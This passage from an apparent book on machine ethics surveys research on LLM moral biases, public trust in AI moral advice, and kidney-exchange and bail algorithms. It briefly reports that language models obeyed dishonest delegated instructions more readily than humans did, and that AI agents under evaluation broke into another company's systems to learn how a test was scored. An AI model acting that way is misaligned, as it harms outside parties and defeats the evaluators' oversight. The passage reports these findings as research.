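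The percentages are high partly because Lee and colleagues selected difficult cases. They had a language model respond to 657 situations as five kinds of philosopher, and kept those where these simulated philosophers disagreed about the outcome. On these cases, the eight models in the table showed omission bias about 30 percent of the time on average, compared with 17 percent on a random sample of all 657.

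The test also has a flaw, because doing nothing is always the "no" answer. A model that says "no" to everything gets the highest possible score for omission bias. Some of Gemma's 55 percent may therefore reflect a preference for the word "no", which Cheung and colleagues found separately. A third version of the question, such as "Will you let your friend go ahead?", could help separate the two biases, because doing nothing would then mean saying "yes".

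None of the eight was among the strongest models of 2026, so the table says little about what a hospital could buy now.

### Whether newer models are more consistent

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) tested much newer models, including Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini 3 Flash. Huang put 20 dilemmas to ten models in 23 configurations, which differed mainly in how much reasoning a model could write before answering. The experiment used about 1.35 million questions. It did not include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, which came out later.

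In each dilemma, one option produces the greater good and the other follows a moral rule. Huang asked whether the model approved of an option, and separately whether it opposed it. Let *p₁* be the probability that the model supports the greater good when "yes" is the answer that supports it, and *p₂* the probability when "no" is. Two numbers then separate the model's opinion from its habit:

opinion = *p₁* + *p₂* – 1

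habit = *p₁* – *p₂*

A model whose answers always support the greater good has *p₁* = *p₂* = 1, so its opinion score is 1 and its habit score is 0. A model that answers "no" to every question has *p₁* = 0 and *p₂* = 1, so its opinion score is 0 and its habit score is –1. If *p₁* is 0.3 and *p₂* is 0.9, the model leans slightly towards the greater good (0.2) and strongly towards answering "no" (–0.6).

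When Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered without written reasoning and the question listed "yes" first, it had a habit of answering "no", measured at –0.91. Huang also reversed the order of the options and showed that –0.70 of this came from a preference for the word "no" and –0.21 from a preference for the last option. Some of the model's answers were unusable, which makes these figures less certain. When Sonnet 4.5 reasoned before answering, the total moved 0.70 closer to zero.

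An ordinary yes/no test would not reveal GPT-5.6-Luna's tendency to choose the affirmative answer. Without reasoning, its bias on such a test was only –0.08. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, and varied which label meant what, Luna leaned towards the affirmative answer by 0.42. It was therefore more likely to approve of something when asked if it approved than when asked if it opposed it. Reasoning reduced this lean to 0.22.

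Every configuration had at least one measurable bias of this sort, and newer models were not reliably better. Opus 5's biases were all small when it reasoned as much as possible, but without reasoning it was affected by the word, the order and the label.

Huang also had 21 of the configurations answer in free text and used other models to classify the answers. Classifiers from two model families agreed on 99.3 percent of the answers. The decisions also correlated well with the models' numerical ratings of the same options, typically at 0.87. The models' judgments of the dilemmas therefore seem fairly stable, and the yes/no format distorts them.

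This matters when deciding whether a program should advise or decide. A program that advises can explain its advice in a paragraph, while one that assigns hospital beds may have to reduce each case to "admit" or "don't admit". The hospital could have the program write out its decision first and a second program classify it.

Huang's results show that an opinion is stable but not that it is right. They also come from 20 familiar dilemmas, which may have been in the models' training data. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* cites Snoswell and colleagues (2026) for the criticism that earlier tests rely on ad hoc collections of cases, which reveal little about general moral competence. This criticism also applies to Huang's dilemmas.

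### Scoring the reasoning

*MoReBench* (2025) scores how a model reasons about a moral problem, regardless of its conclusion. Fifty-three experts, most with doctorates, wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 situations, with at least 20 for each situation. In some situations a person wants advice, and in others an AI system has to act by itself. Each criterion has a weight from –3, for something that would badly damage an answer, to +3, for something essential.

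In the case of the bed, the list might give +3 for mentioning the promise to A, +2 for comparing the patients' chances, and –3 for recommending that the doctor falsify a record. An answer that mentions the chances but not the promise would miss the +3 whichever patient it chose.

The researchers applied the criteria to the reasoning that 14 models wrote before their final answers:

| Kind of criterion | Average share satisfied | Lowest model | Highest model |
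| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identifying what matters | 52.7% | 32.1% | 69.1% |
| Reasoning clearly | 53.6% | 32.1% | 71.0% |
| Weighing considerations logically | 47.9% | 26.9% | 65.1% |
| Helping to resolve the dilemma | 50.1% | 27.0% | 71.1% |
| Avoiding harmful advice | 81.1% | 72.0% | 85.5% |

The models included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3. They were much better at avoiding harmful advice than at weighing one consideration against another. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, discussed the use of AI in mental health care without considering the patients. (The paper's text gives an average of 41.5 percent for logical weighing, but the figures for the 14 models average 47.9 percent.) Scores on mathematics and programming tests did not predict scores on this test.

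The researchers also asked experts to write high-quality reasoning of about 500 words on 30 of the cases, and this reasoning scored 0.53 to 0.55 on average, where 1 is perfect. This overall score can't be compared directly with the percentages in the table, but it shows that even good reasoning leaves out many items on a list of 20 or more. The percentages therefore don't necessarily mean that the models miss half of what matters.

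The scores also depend on how much a model writes down. Smaller models often scored higher than larger ones from the same family, perhaps because they spelled out more steps. For models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, the researchers usually saw only a summary of the reasoning, which may have left out some considerations. Another language model assigned the scores, and these agreed fairly well with human experts' scores.

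A doctor normally reads the model's final answer. Under the ordinary scoring method, models with better reasoning did not reliably give better final answers. The quality of the reasoning and of the final answers were correlated only after the researchers adjusted the scores for length, and the correlation was moderate.

In another 150 cases, the models had to reason according to a particular moral theory. They satisfied about 65 percent of the criteria for Bentham's utilitarianism and 66 percent for Kant's ethics, but only 58 percent for Aristotle's virtue ethics. A hospital may therefore get worse advice if it asks a model to follow Aristotle than if it asks for the utilitarian reasoning that JEREMY uses.

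A language model's own moral view is hard to identify because the same model can argue for several theories. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Haas and colleagues, who published a guide to evaluating moral competence the same year, regard this as a central difficulty. A model may answer from several incompatible moral perspectives without consistently holding any of them.

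Haas and colleagues also distinguish moral performance (giving acceptable answers) from moral competence (giving them for the right reasons). *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) takes up their "facsimile problem", that a model may imitate the form of moral reasoning without any stable commitments behind it. A list of criteria can't easily detect this, because a good imitation would mention the right things. Huang's kind of test usefully supplements *MoReBench* because it asks about the same case in different forms, which can reveal the imitation.

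### Whose interests a machine serves

The Andersons hoped that machines would be fairer than people because designers could leave out human selfishness. A result from Cheung and colleagues' first study seems to support them. Nine of its questions, such as whether to save water during a drought, set self-interest against the good of a group. The models gave more altruistic answers than people did.

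But the models had no gardens to water, so they were recommending that somebody else make a sacrifice, which is easier than making one. Such advice is still useful, since people are often too lenient with themselves, but it doesn't show what a model would do if its user told it to take more than his share.

In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) had people delegate tasks to human agents or language models and let them ask the agent to cheat. People did not always ask machines to cheat more often than they asked humans. But when the instructions were fully dishonest, machines were far more likely than humans to carry them out. A prohibition written for the specific task reduced the cheating but usually did not eliminate it. The 2025 experiments don't cover GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5.

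The machines gained nothing by cheating, but a machine without interests also lacks the shame or fear of getting caught that might make a human agent refuse. A robot soldier ordered to shoot prisoners has the same weakness.

A machine with no interests of its own can still serve its makers' interests. If chatbot training does make models favour inaction, one possible reason is that a company gets into less trouble when its chatbot advises against doing something than when it recommends an action that goes badly. Cheung and colleagues' experiment suggests that the company's idea of a good chatbot can affect the advice a user gets about an unrelated moral problem, though it doesn't show that anybody intended models to favour inaction.

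A machine can also pursue a goal that training gave it, at other people's expense. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that AI agents taking a test had broken into another company's systems, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored. Neither the break-in nor the aggressive version of Vanderelst and Winfield's robot required human selfishness.

These results are evidence against the inference in step 3, from having no interests of one's own to weighing everyone alike.

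### A taste for machine-written text

A machine can also be partial in a way that benefits nobody in particular. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) gave language models pairs of descriptions of the same thing, one written by a person and one by a language model, and asked which item they would recommend. The items were 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B, and each both wrote descriptions and chose between them.

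A preference for the machine's description would be reasonable if it was simply better written. So the researchers also asked people to choose, without saying who had written what:

| Item | Writer | People chose the machine's text | Models chose it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Products | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% |
| Papers | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% |
| Films | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% |
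| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% |

The gap is very large for products and absent for films that GPT-3.5 described. The human figures are rough because only 13 research assistants took part, six for each kind of item. But a gap of 53 percentage points is probably too large to be due to which assistants happened to take part.

The models' choices also depended on which description came first. Laurito and colleagues explain how this can make a strong preference look weak. Suppose a model picks the first description 80 percent of the time regardless of content, and picks the machine's text in 90 percent of the remaining cases. If each pair is shown in both orders, the model will pick the machine's text 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 90 = 58 percent of the time.

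In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) analysed the original data and found no clear evidence that models favour their own writing. Every model had judged every other model's texts, so he could test whether a model chose its own text more often than expected, given that text's popularity with all the models and the model's general preference for machine-written text. The difference was 1.9 percentage points, small enough to be due to chance. The test would very probably have detected a difference of five points, but it can't rule out a much smaller one.

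The models therefore tend to favor machine-written text in general, and these data show no sign that they favor their own. Suppose the hospital's program reads letters from A's and B's families, and B's daughter used a chatbot to write hers. The program has nothing to gain from either letter, but it may still rate hers higher, which would put A at a disadvantage. Both families could use chatbots, but Laurito and colleagues object that this would amount to a tax on anyone who wants fair treatment.

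These models are old by the standards of 2026, and Żatuchin reanalysed their choices without testing new models. A hospital could repeat the experiment on its own program fairly cheaply by rewriting one letter in each pair without changing the facts.

### Unequal values on different lives

*Utility Engineering* (2025) directly challenges the idea of an impartial machine. Mazeika and colleagues looked for values that models had acquired without anyone programming them in. They gave models many choices between outcomes and checked whether the choices fit a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number so that the model tends to choose the outcome with the higher number. They report that the choices of more capable models fit such a function better, and that some of the resulting values are troubling, including valuing some people's lives more than others'.

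Numbers like these can reveal a preference that doesn't show up in answers to direct questions. Suppose a model's answer to a direct question is that all lives are equal, but it is just as likely to choose saving one person from group X as saving three from group Y. In its choices, one life in X then counts as much as three in Y. If it used the same rate to allocate the bed, it would violate the equal weighting in step 3.

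No utility function can represent choices that go in a circle, such as preferring X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) treats avoiding such circles as a test of moral competence. Passing doesn't make a model fair, though. A model that always counted one life in one place as worth three in another would pass, and its consistency would make the unfairness more systematic.

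The main doubt about the method is whether forced choices reveal values at all. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" was enough to alter models' moral choices. They concluded that earlier claims about models' moral judgments could not be upheld. *Utility Engineering* also relies on choices between pairs, though they were not criticising it in particular.

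Showing each pair in both orders weakens this objection, because a habit of choosing the first option then pulls the result towards 50 percent, as in Laurito and colleagues' example. That can hide a preference for one group of people, but can't easily create one. Huang's evidence also suggests that models' answers reflect stable opinions as well as the effects of wording, at least on his 20 dilemmas.

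A more serious problem is that a choice between "one person from X" and "three people from Y" leaves out almost everything a decision-maker would want to know. The model may favour people from X because it treats membership of X as a sign of poverty or danger, and so of greater need. That would still be a poor way to judge an individual, but it wouldn't mean that the model gives her life more value. The choice also doesn't show whether the model would still consider her group if it had her full medical record.

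The hospital can test the program for partiality by running several hundred real records through it twice, changing only the patient's nationality the second time. If the program then gives the bed to a different patient, it is partial, whatever the reason. The same test works for insurance, religion or surname. It would not show whether the program should count survivors or years of life, but it does not need to, because both methods forbid moving the bed for such a reason.

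## Experiments on how people judge machines' moral decisions

Besides testing the program, the hospital could ask people whether the program's reasons seem good and whether they would want it to assign the bed. Psychologists have run many experiments on both questions, and people often rate a machine's moral reasoning highly without wanting the machine to decide.

### GPT-4 against philosophy students

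Stahl predicted that computers would fail the Moral Turing Test, in which judges try to tell a machine's moral talk from a person's. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) tried a version of the test on GPT-4. They collected short explanations of why ten acts, from holding a man at gunpoint to wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, were or were not wrong. Sixty-eight undergraduates on an introductory philosophy course wrote the human explanations. The researchers kept the best of these for each act, but used GPT-4's first answer.

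A representative sample of 286 American adults compared pairs of explanations, one by GPT-4 and one by a student. They had not yet been told that a machine had written any of them, and only seven guessed that one was involved. Participants favoured GPT-4 on seven of ten measures, including virtue, fairness and trustworthiness, and saw no clear difference in compassion, emotion or bias. GPT-4's lead was reliable but not huge. The median participant chose it as the more intelligent author in three more pairs than they chose the student, and as the more virtuous author in only one more.

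The researchers then told participants that a chatbot had written one explanation in each pair and asked them to identify it. They were typically right about 70 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. GPT-4 therefore failed the original test, but it passed the comparative version, in which a machine only has to seem no less moral than the person.

Stahl's prediction came true, though probably not for his reason. He expected people to recognize a computer because it didn't understand moral words. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that people recognized GPT-4 because its explanations were too good. About 68 percent of participants remarked at least once on how rational or unemotional one of the explanations was. About 70 percent mentioned word choice, and as many mentioned length.

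One of their results does not fit this suggestion well. GPT-4's lead in quality was larger for acts that harm somebody than for breaches of custom, such as the T-shirt. If quality had been the main clue, people should have spotted the machine more often in the harmful cases, but they spotted it slightly less often (70 percent against 73). Style may have mattered more. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a published reply, attributes even the high ratings to style.

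The experiment was also a weaker test of GPT-4 than Stahl's argument requires. Stahl doubted that a computer could take part in moral conversation, but participants read only one answer and could not ask a follow-up question. Threatening a man with a gun is obviously wrong, so the participants were mostly comparing explanations of easy verdicts.

Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, used harder cases, including the trolley and footbridge dilemmas, and paid participants for each correct identification. Participants identified the source of an answer correctly 64 percent of the time with one version of GPT-3.5 and 71 percent with a more advanced version. The researchers then had a language model shorten the first version's answers and add typing errors. Accuracy fell below 60 percent but stayed above chance. These edits made the machine harder to identify without improving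 its moral judgment, which is a good reason not to use the test to decide whether a machine is qualified to make moral decisions.

GPT-3.5 was already very old when this study appeared, so the exact percentages say little about current chatbots.

### A newspaper ethicist as the rival

A 2025 study by Danica Dillion and colleagues used a more demanding standard than undergraduates. It compared GPT-4o's advice on 50 dilemmas with that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher who answers readers' dilemmas in the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. According to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, 900 people recruited online rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* reports that they saw no significant difference in nuance.

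Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) point out in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* that some of these columns may have been in GPT-4o's training data. For their own comparison, they used GPT-4 and 20 columns published after its release. They also gave the model one of Appiah's replies to imitate, so that style would matter less.

The raters included academics and clergy with expertise in ethics, business students, and people recruited online. Raters who scored one piece of advice at a time found GPT-4's about as useful as Appiah's. Those who had to choose between the two picked GPT-4's 57 percent of the time. The online group preferred it most clearly, at about 60 percent. The experts picked it 55.5 percent of the time, but only 11 of them made this comparison, so their preference could easily be due to chance.

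GPT-4's lead over Appiah was smaller than one might expect from its results against the students. That could be because Appiah is a stronger opponent or because the machine was copying his style, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

### The same words under another name

In a second experiment, Meincke and colleagues asked 642 people to imagine that they had written to the column themselves. Some chose between a human expert and ChatGPT before seeing any advice. Others read both pieces of advice, with or without labels showing who wrote each, and chose the more useful one.

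| What participants saw | Share choosing the AI |
| --- | --- |
| Only the dilemma | 27.4% |
| Both pieces of advice, with labels | 46.8% |
| Both pieces of advice, without labels | 53.7% |

The first two rows are hard to compare because the groups answered different questions. The first group said whom they would rather ask, while the second said which text was more useful, and somebody can admire a text and still prefer to ask a person. Meincke and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Some of the jump between the rows may still come from people overcoming a prejudice once they see good advice. Comparing the second row with the third is safer, because the question and the texts are identical. The labels alone lowered the machine's figure by about seven percentage points.

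In Garcia and colleagues' experiment, participants likewise agreed less with judgments they believed came from a machine, regardless of who had written them. In the most troubling dilemmas, such as pushing a man off the footbridge, they agreed more with the answers the machine had written, but tended to attribute the answers they liked to humans.

A label doesn't make advice worse, so if people rate the same text differently depending on its label, their ratings reflect something besides the quality of the text.

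### Why a higher rating doesn't make an answer right

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, told Scientific American that it is "wrongheaded" to assume that the average of crowd workers' casual judgments is more reliable than Appiah's judgment. He thinks a reader in a hurry might reject an answer Appiah had reached after long thought. Meincke and colleagues' study partly answers this objection by including experts, but experts can also mistake fluent writing for good judgment.

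Experiments on persuasion give a more direct reason for doubt. *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment* reports that ChatGPT argued sometimes for and sometimes against sacrificing one life to save five, depending on the question's wording. Its advice influenced people's judgments even though it can't have been right both times.

Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, tested how people respond to advice on everyday dilemmas. In one, you have agreed to sell your laptop to your uncle for $200 and then discover that a stranger would pay $300. GPT-4o wrote one paragraph in favour of keeping the promise and another in favour of taking the extra money. The researchers gave each of 189 people advice in one direction only, and told some that it came from a human philosopher and others that it came from ChatGPT.

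On a 100-point scale, people who read selfish advice ended up about 13 points closer to the selfish option than people who read altruistic advice. Those who thought the advice came from the philosopher rated their adviser as more reliable but were no more persuaded. So a machine can influence people even if they distrust it.

In a second study, with 490 people, Landes and colleagues let participants find out how good their adviser was before it gave them moral advice. Half of them used a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to be useless. When asked how to deal with lazy teammates, it recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant. Participants gave it very low ratings. But when it then gave them a sensible-looking paragraph about a moral dilemma, they shifted their answers about as much as people who had used a good chatbot.

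In a third study, a recommendation with good reasons persuaded people no more than one with no reasons, although absurd reasons may have put them off. People did not seem to be judging each piece of advice on its merits, though it would be reasonable to do that even with a bad adviser. The researchers conclude that people decide separately for each answer whether to defer to the machine, and do so if the answer seems good enough.

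This casts doubt on the idea that a flawed program is still useful to a doctor who can tell its good suggestions from its bad ones. She knows far more about intensive care than these participants knew about their advisers, so she may well do better, but the hospital shouldn't assume she will.

### Who people want to decide

In *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (2018), Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray reported nine studies on whether people want machines to make moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and war. People generally preferred a human decision-maker, even when the machine's decision turned out well, partly because they thought machines can neither fully think nor fully feel.

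Bigman and Gray also tried to make machines more acceptable by limiting them to advice and by making them seem more expert or more capable of feeling. Some of these changes showed promise, but people's aversion was hard to remove.

Like Véliz, participants in such studies are suspicious of a decision-maker that feels nothing. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study in which a robot or a human advised on military decisions, found this suspicion among soldiers too. One objected that the robot "is a computer program and does not know moral correctness". Others agreed with its recommendation but gave their own reasons, such as that fewer people would die, and nobody mentioned following it blindly. But the soldiers were describing their own thinking, and people may not notice when advice has influenced them. The laptop experiments by Landes and colleagues, whose results seem less reassuring,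 instead measured how far people's answers moved.

Aversion to algorithms does not always depend on how well they perform. *Hiding Behind Machines* describes earlier experiments in which some people preferred humans even after watching an algorithm outperform them. In another experiment, people were strongly averse to delegating a task to an algorithm when the result would affect someone else.

People can have a sensible reason for this. A participant in *Human preferences for cognitive and emotional capabilities in robots* wrote that those who "cannot be held accountable should not be able to make moral decisions". This is close to Himma's argument and has the same limits.

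### Distrust of machines that add up the good

JEREMY, the hospital's program and HedonMed all try to produce the greatest total good. Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, found that people expect machines to reason in this utilitarian way, but trust both human and artificial advisers less when they do. Medical Economics reports that trust fell especially in cases involving direct harm. According to Digital Journal, even participants who agreed with a machine's advice expected to disagree with it in future.

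*Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) summarises a study of 6,896 people in 12 countries. Participants generally trusted human advisers more than artificial ones, particularly when the advice was utilitarian. They still moved their own judgments towards the machine's advice, especially when it appealed to moral rules.

Garcia and colleagues similarly found that words such as "lives", "save" and "deaths" in a justification predicted that people would disagree with it, while "murder" predicted agreement. But the cost-benefit words appeared mainly in the most disturbing dilemmas, so people may have been reacting to the dilemma as much as to the weighing of costs and benefits.

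Other experiments seem to show the opposite. *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* describes work by Bertram Malle and colleagues, in which people found it more permissible for a robot than for a human to sacrifice one person to save four. They blamed a human considerably more for acting than for holding back, but blamed the robot almost as much for holding back. These participants came close to the view of Talbot, Jenkins and Purves that robots should do whatever has the best consequences. (Takanori Komatsu and colleagues, however, found no difference between humans and robots.)

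The results are compatible because judging an act is different from choosing an adviser. You might think a robot at the trolley lever should save the four and still not want to discuss your mother's care with a machine that reasons that way. Myers and Everett's result therefore applies mainly to advisers. Malle's is more relevant to a machine that decides, although his robot faced a sudden emergency, whereas a hospital program would follow a policy that someone had approved in advance.

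Distrust of utilitarian reasoning may also matter less in the bed case than in the footbridge case. The program leaves someone without a bed because there is only one, and it doesn't use anyone's death to save others. But this distinction may not comfort a family told that their father was denied the bed because another patient had seven more expected years of life.

A manufacturer could avoid the distrust by hiding the sum and printing a kinder explanation. As with HedonMed, people would like the program better because they knew less about its decisions, and the doctor would have a harder time finding its mistakes.

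### Researchers' own views

Specialists disagree too, even though they know more about machines than the public does. In *Perspectives about artificial moral agents* (2021), Andreia Martinho, Adam Poulsen and colleagues surveyed scholars of AI ethics using Q-methodology, a technique for finding shared viewpoints. Participants rank a set of statements by how much they agree with them, and a statistical analysis groups people with similar rankings. Two scholars might both accept that machines could be fairer than judges, but if one ranks this statement near the top and the other near the middle, they may belong to different groups.

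The analysis produced five viewpoints. One is that machine ethics is the way forward, and another is that verifying that a machine behaves ethically is safe and sufficient. A third emphasises moral uncertainty and the need for human values to keep machines from creating a moral dystopia. The fourth, that machines cannot be moral at all, directly contradicts the fifth, that they could be morally superior to us.

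The method is good at finding out which opinions go together, but it isn't designed to measure how common each one is, so it doesn't show that the five viewpoints are equally common. The survey does show that the claim in step 4, that a machine could choose better than people, has serious supporters as well as opponents among those who study the subject. A ranking can't show whether the supporters are right, because that depends on their arguments.

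### Acceptance and competence

If every patient in the city came to love or hate the hospital's program overnight, it would make exactly as many mistakes the next day. So people's opinions of the program can't show whether it is qualified to assign the bed.

How people judge the program can still bear on whether the hospital may use it. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* separates whether a machine's moral outputs are justified from whether they are politically legitimate. A public hospital that must choose between saving the most people and saving the most years of life is choosing for people who disagree, and it owes them some say. Surveys can help it find out what they would accept. But majority approval doesn't settle whether a rule is legitimate, since most people might be happy with one that neglects patients with a rare disease.

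Moor's example of the woman who would rather choose her own meal also shows that a preference can be a reason by itself. If patients want a person to make the decision because they want somebody to hear them out, the hospital should count that as a drawback of automation. But if their only reason is a false belief that the program can't read their records, the hospital should correct the belief and ask them again.

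Whether people accept a machine's advice also affects the results. If the program finds 20 good transfers a year but the doctors don't trust it and reject 15, patients benefit from only five. Meincke and colleagues suggest letting people consider a machine's arguments before they learn where the arguments came from, but they warn that this raises questions of manipulation. In a hospital, hiding the source at first would also deprive the doctor of useful information, because she may know what kinds of mistakes the program tends to make.

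The hospital also has to worry that doctors will trust the program too much. It could put deliberately bad recommendations into simulated cases and count how many the doctors accept. If they accept most, the program is in effect making the decisions.

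## Algorithms and AI systems given decisions about people

Software already helps to choose which patients get a kidney, which defendants courts release before trial and which employees lose their jobs. In 2025 the Albanian government gave a chatbot the title of minister. The record of these systems is better evidence than a laboratory prototype of what happens when machines take part in decisions about people.

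### Four pairs and a kidney short

A patient with failing kidneys often has a relative or friend who is willing to donate one but whose blood or tissue type doesn't match. A kidney exchange gathers many such pairs and looks for swaps among them. *Operation Frames and Clubs in Kidney Exchange* (Farina, Dickerson and Sandholm, 2017) describes the usual kinds. Two pairs can swap donors, or three can pass kidneys round in a circle. An altruist willing to give to anyone can also start a chain, in which each patient's donor gives to the next patient.

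Suppose an exchange has four pairs and no altruist. Donor 1 can give only to patient 2, and so can donor 4. Donor 2 can give to patient 1 or 3, and donor 3 to patient 1 or 4. A coordinator working by hand might quickly notice that pairs 1 and 2 can swap. But there are two better exchanges:

| Exchange | Transplants | Left without a kidney |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pairs 1 and 2 swap | 2 | Patients 3 and 4 |
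| Donor 1 to patient 2, donor 2 to patient 3, donor 3 to patient 1 | 3 | Patient 4 |
| Donor 2 to patient 3, donor 3 to patient 4, donor 4 to patient 2 | 3 | Patient 1 |

Every possible kidney exchange includes pair 2, so only one can go ahead. Software that compares them all gets a kidney to one more patient than a coordinator who stops at the obvious swap.

Kidney exchanges usually limit circles to two or three pairs because all the operations in a circle take place at the same time, and a circle of three pairs needs six. The operations are simultaneous so that a husband can't change his mind about donating once his wife has received her kidney.

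This limit makes the problem hard. If exchanges used only two-way swaps, or allowed circles of any length, a computer could find the best set quickly. In 2007 David Abraham, Avrim Blum and Tuomas Sandholm proved that with a limit of three the problem is NP-hard, and so probably intractable. The main difficulty is finding the best combination of circles that don't share a pair, because there are far too many combinations to check one by one. Listing the circles is easier, since 1,000 pairs can form at most about 332 million circles of three.

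Abraham, Blum and Sandholm nevertheless wrote a program that found the best combination for simulated pools of 10,000 pairs. It first finds the best combination from a short list of circles. It then gives each pair a value that reflects how much the total depends on that pair. If a circle that isn't on the list would produce more transplants than the sum of its pairs' values, the program adds that circle and solves the problem again. When no such circle remains, adding more circles to the list can't improve the total.

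With our four pairs, the program might begin with only the swap between pairs 1 and 2. The best total is then two transplants, and the program can give pair 2 a price of 2 and everyone else a price of 0. The circle of pairs 1, 2 and 3 would produce three transplants for a price of 2, so the program adds it. The best total and pair 2's price both rise to 3. The circle of pairs 2, 3 and 4 would also produce three transplants, but its price is now 3, so adding it can't raise the total. This proves that three transplants is the most possible.

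In larger pools, this method sometimes returns half of one circle and half of another, which no surgeon can carry out. The program then considers two cases, one where a particular circle goes ahead and one where it doesn't. In the worst case this could take far too long to be practical, but real pools are usually much easier to solve.

*Approximation of barter exchanges with cycle length constraints* (2016) found a similar gap between theory and practice. It proves that no fast method can guarantee results arbitrarily close to the best in every pool, assuming that certain problems computer scientists believe are hard really are hard. But the two fast methods it proposes came very close to the best result on simulated data.

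Kidney exchange is the closest real case to the argument that a machine should decide because it considers every option. Instead of examining every combination of transplants, the software can prove that it hasn't missed a better one, which is just as good. A human coordinator couldn't do that for a thousand patient-donor pairs.

The proof covers only the exchanges that people allow the software to search. Farina and colleagues proposed letting up to two of a patient's donors give kidneys in return for one kidney for that patient, and found that this would further increase welfare. Software running under the ordinary rules would never find such an exchange, however well it searched.

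The best exchange also depends on estimates of how likely each transplant is to go ahead. A planned transplant can fall through because a final blood test reveals a mismatch or a donor falls ill. Suppose each transplant in our example has the same independent chance, *p*, of going ahead, and one failure cancels the whole exchange. The swap then produces 2*p*² transplants on average, and a circle of three produces 3*p*³. The circle is better if *p* is 80 percent (1.54 transplants to 1.28), but the swap is better if *p* is 60 percent (0.72 to 0.65). A program that only counts planned transplants would choose the circle in both cases.

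The hospitals that supply the data can also undermine the result. If pairs 1 and 2 are at the same hospital, it could arrange their swap itself and never enter them in the exchange. Both its patients would get kidneys, but patients 3 and 4 would get none, and the total would fall from three transplants to two. Better search wouldn't prevent this, because it can't find pairs that hospitals haven't entered. Researchers have studied this kind of free riding by hospitals for years, and *Operational research approaches and mathematical models for kidney exchange* (2025) cites several of their papers.

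### Patient 1 or patient 4

Both circles produce three transplants, so the software needs another rule to choose between patients 1 and 4. Exchanges give patients weights, or priority points, to break such ties. A committee usually sets the weights, for example by giving extra points to patients who are hard to match.

In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman and colleagues (2020) asked members of the public to choose between imaginary patients who differed in age, drinking habits and general health, and estimated a weight for each type of patient from the answers. Their program used the weights only to choose between solutions with equal numbers of transplants, so a public preference for younger patients could affect who got a kidney but could not reduce the number of people who got one.

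If a program added up the weights without that restriction, one patient with a weight of 5 would count for more than two with a weight of 2 each, and the exchange might carry out fewer transplants to reach a favoured patient.

Weights set by asking the public can still be wrong. People may give heavy drinkers lower priority because they expect the kidney to fail sooner, which doctors can check, or because they think drinkers deserve less, which many ethicists would reject. The program receives only the choices, so it can't distinguish between these reasons.

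People also disagree. If 70 percent would choose patient 1 and 30 percent would choose patient 4, a fixed weight based on the majority gives patient 1 the kidney in every such tie. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) proposes estimating the range of people's preferences and drawing new weights from it each time, so that minority views sometimes prevail. This would give patient 4 a chance, but the software also can't determine whether a minority's moral view should win by lottery.

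The software's role lies between adviser and decider. Transplant teams retest the proposed matches, and donors and patients can refuse. But nobody works out by hand whether patient 1 or patient 4 should be in the exchange, so the program in effect makes that choice, using rules that people have set and are responsible for.

The kidney exchange algorithm does its job well partly because the job has a combination of features that is rare in decisions about people. Nearly everyone agrees that three transplants are better than two, and the exchange can count how many take place. Patients join because they want a kidney, and no patient loses one they already had.

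### What released defendants reveal, and jailed ones don't

A judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial has to predict whether the defendant will return to court and whether he will commit a crime in the meantime. A program that learns from records seems well suited to making these predictions.

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained such a program on New York City court records and simulated what would have happened if it had chosen whom to jail. According to the US Bureau of Justice Assistance's digest of their 2017 working paper, the program could reduce failures to appear by 24.7 percent, and all other crime by 11.1 percent, while jailing as many people as the judges did. Alternatively, it could jail 42 percent fewer people with no increase in failures to appear. Kleinberg and colleagues also found that the program could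 achieve such gains while reducing racial disparities.

A court learns how people behave after release only if it releases them. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that researchers have to evaluate a new system with data that the old one produced.

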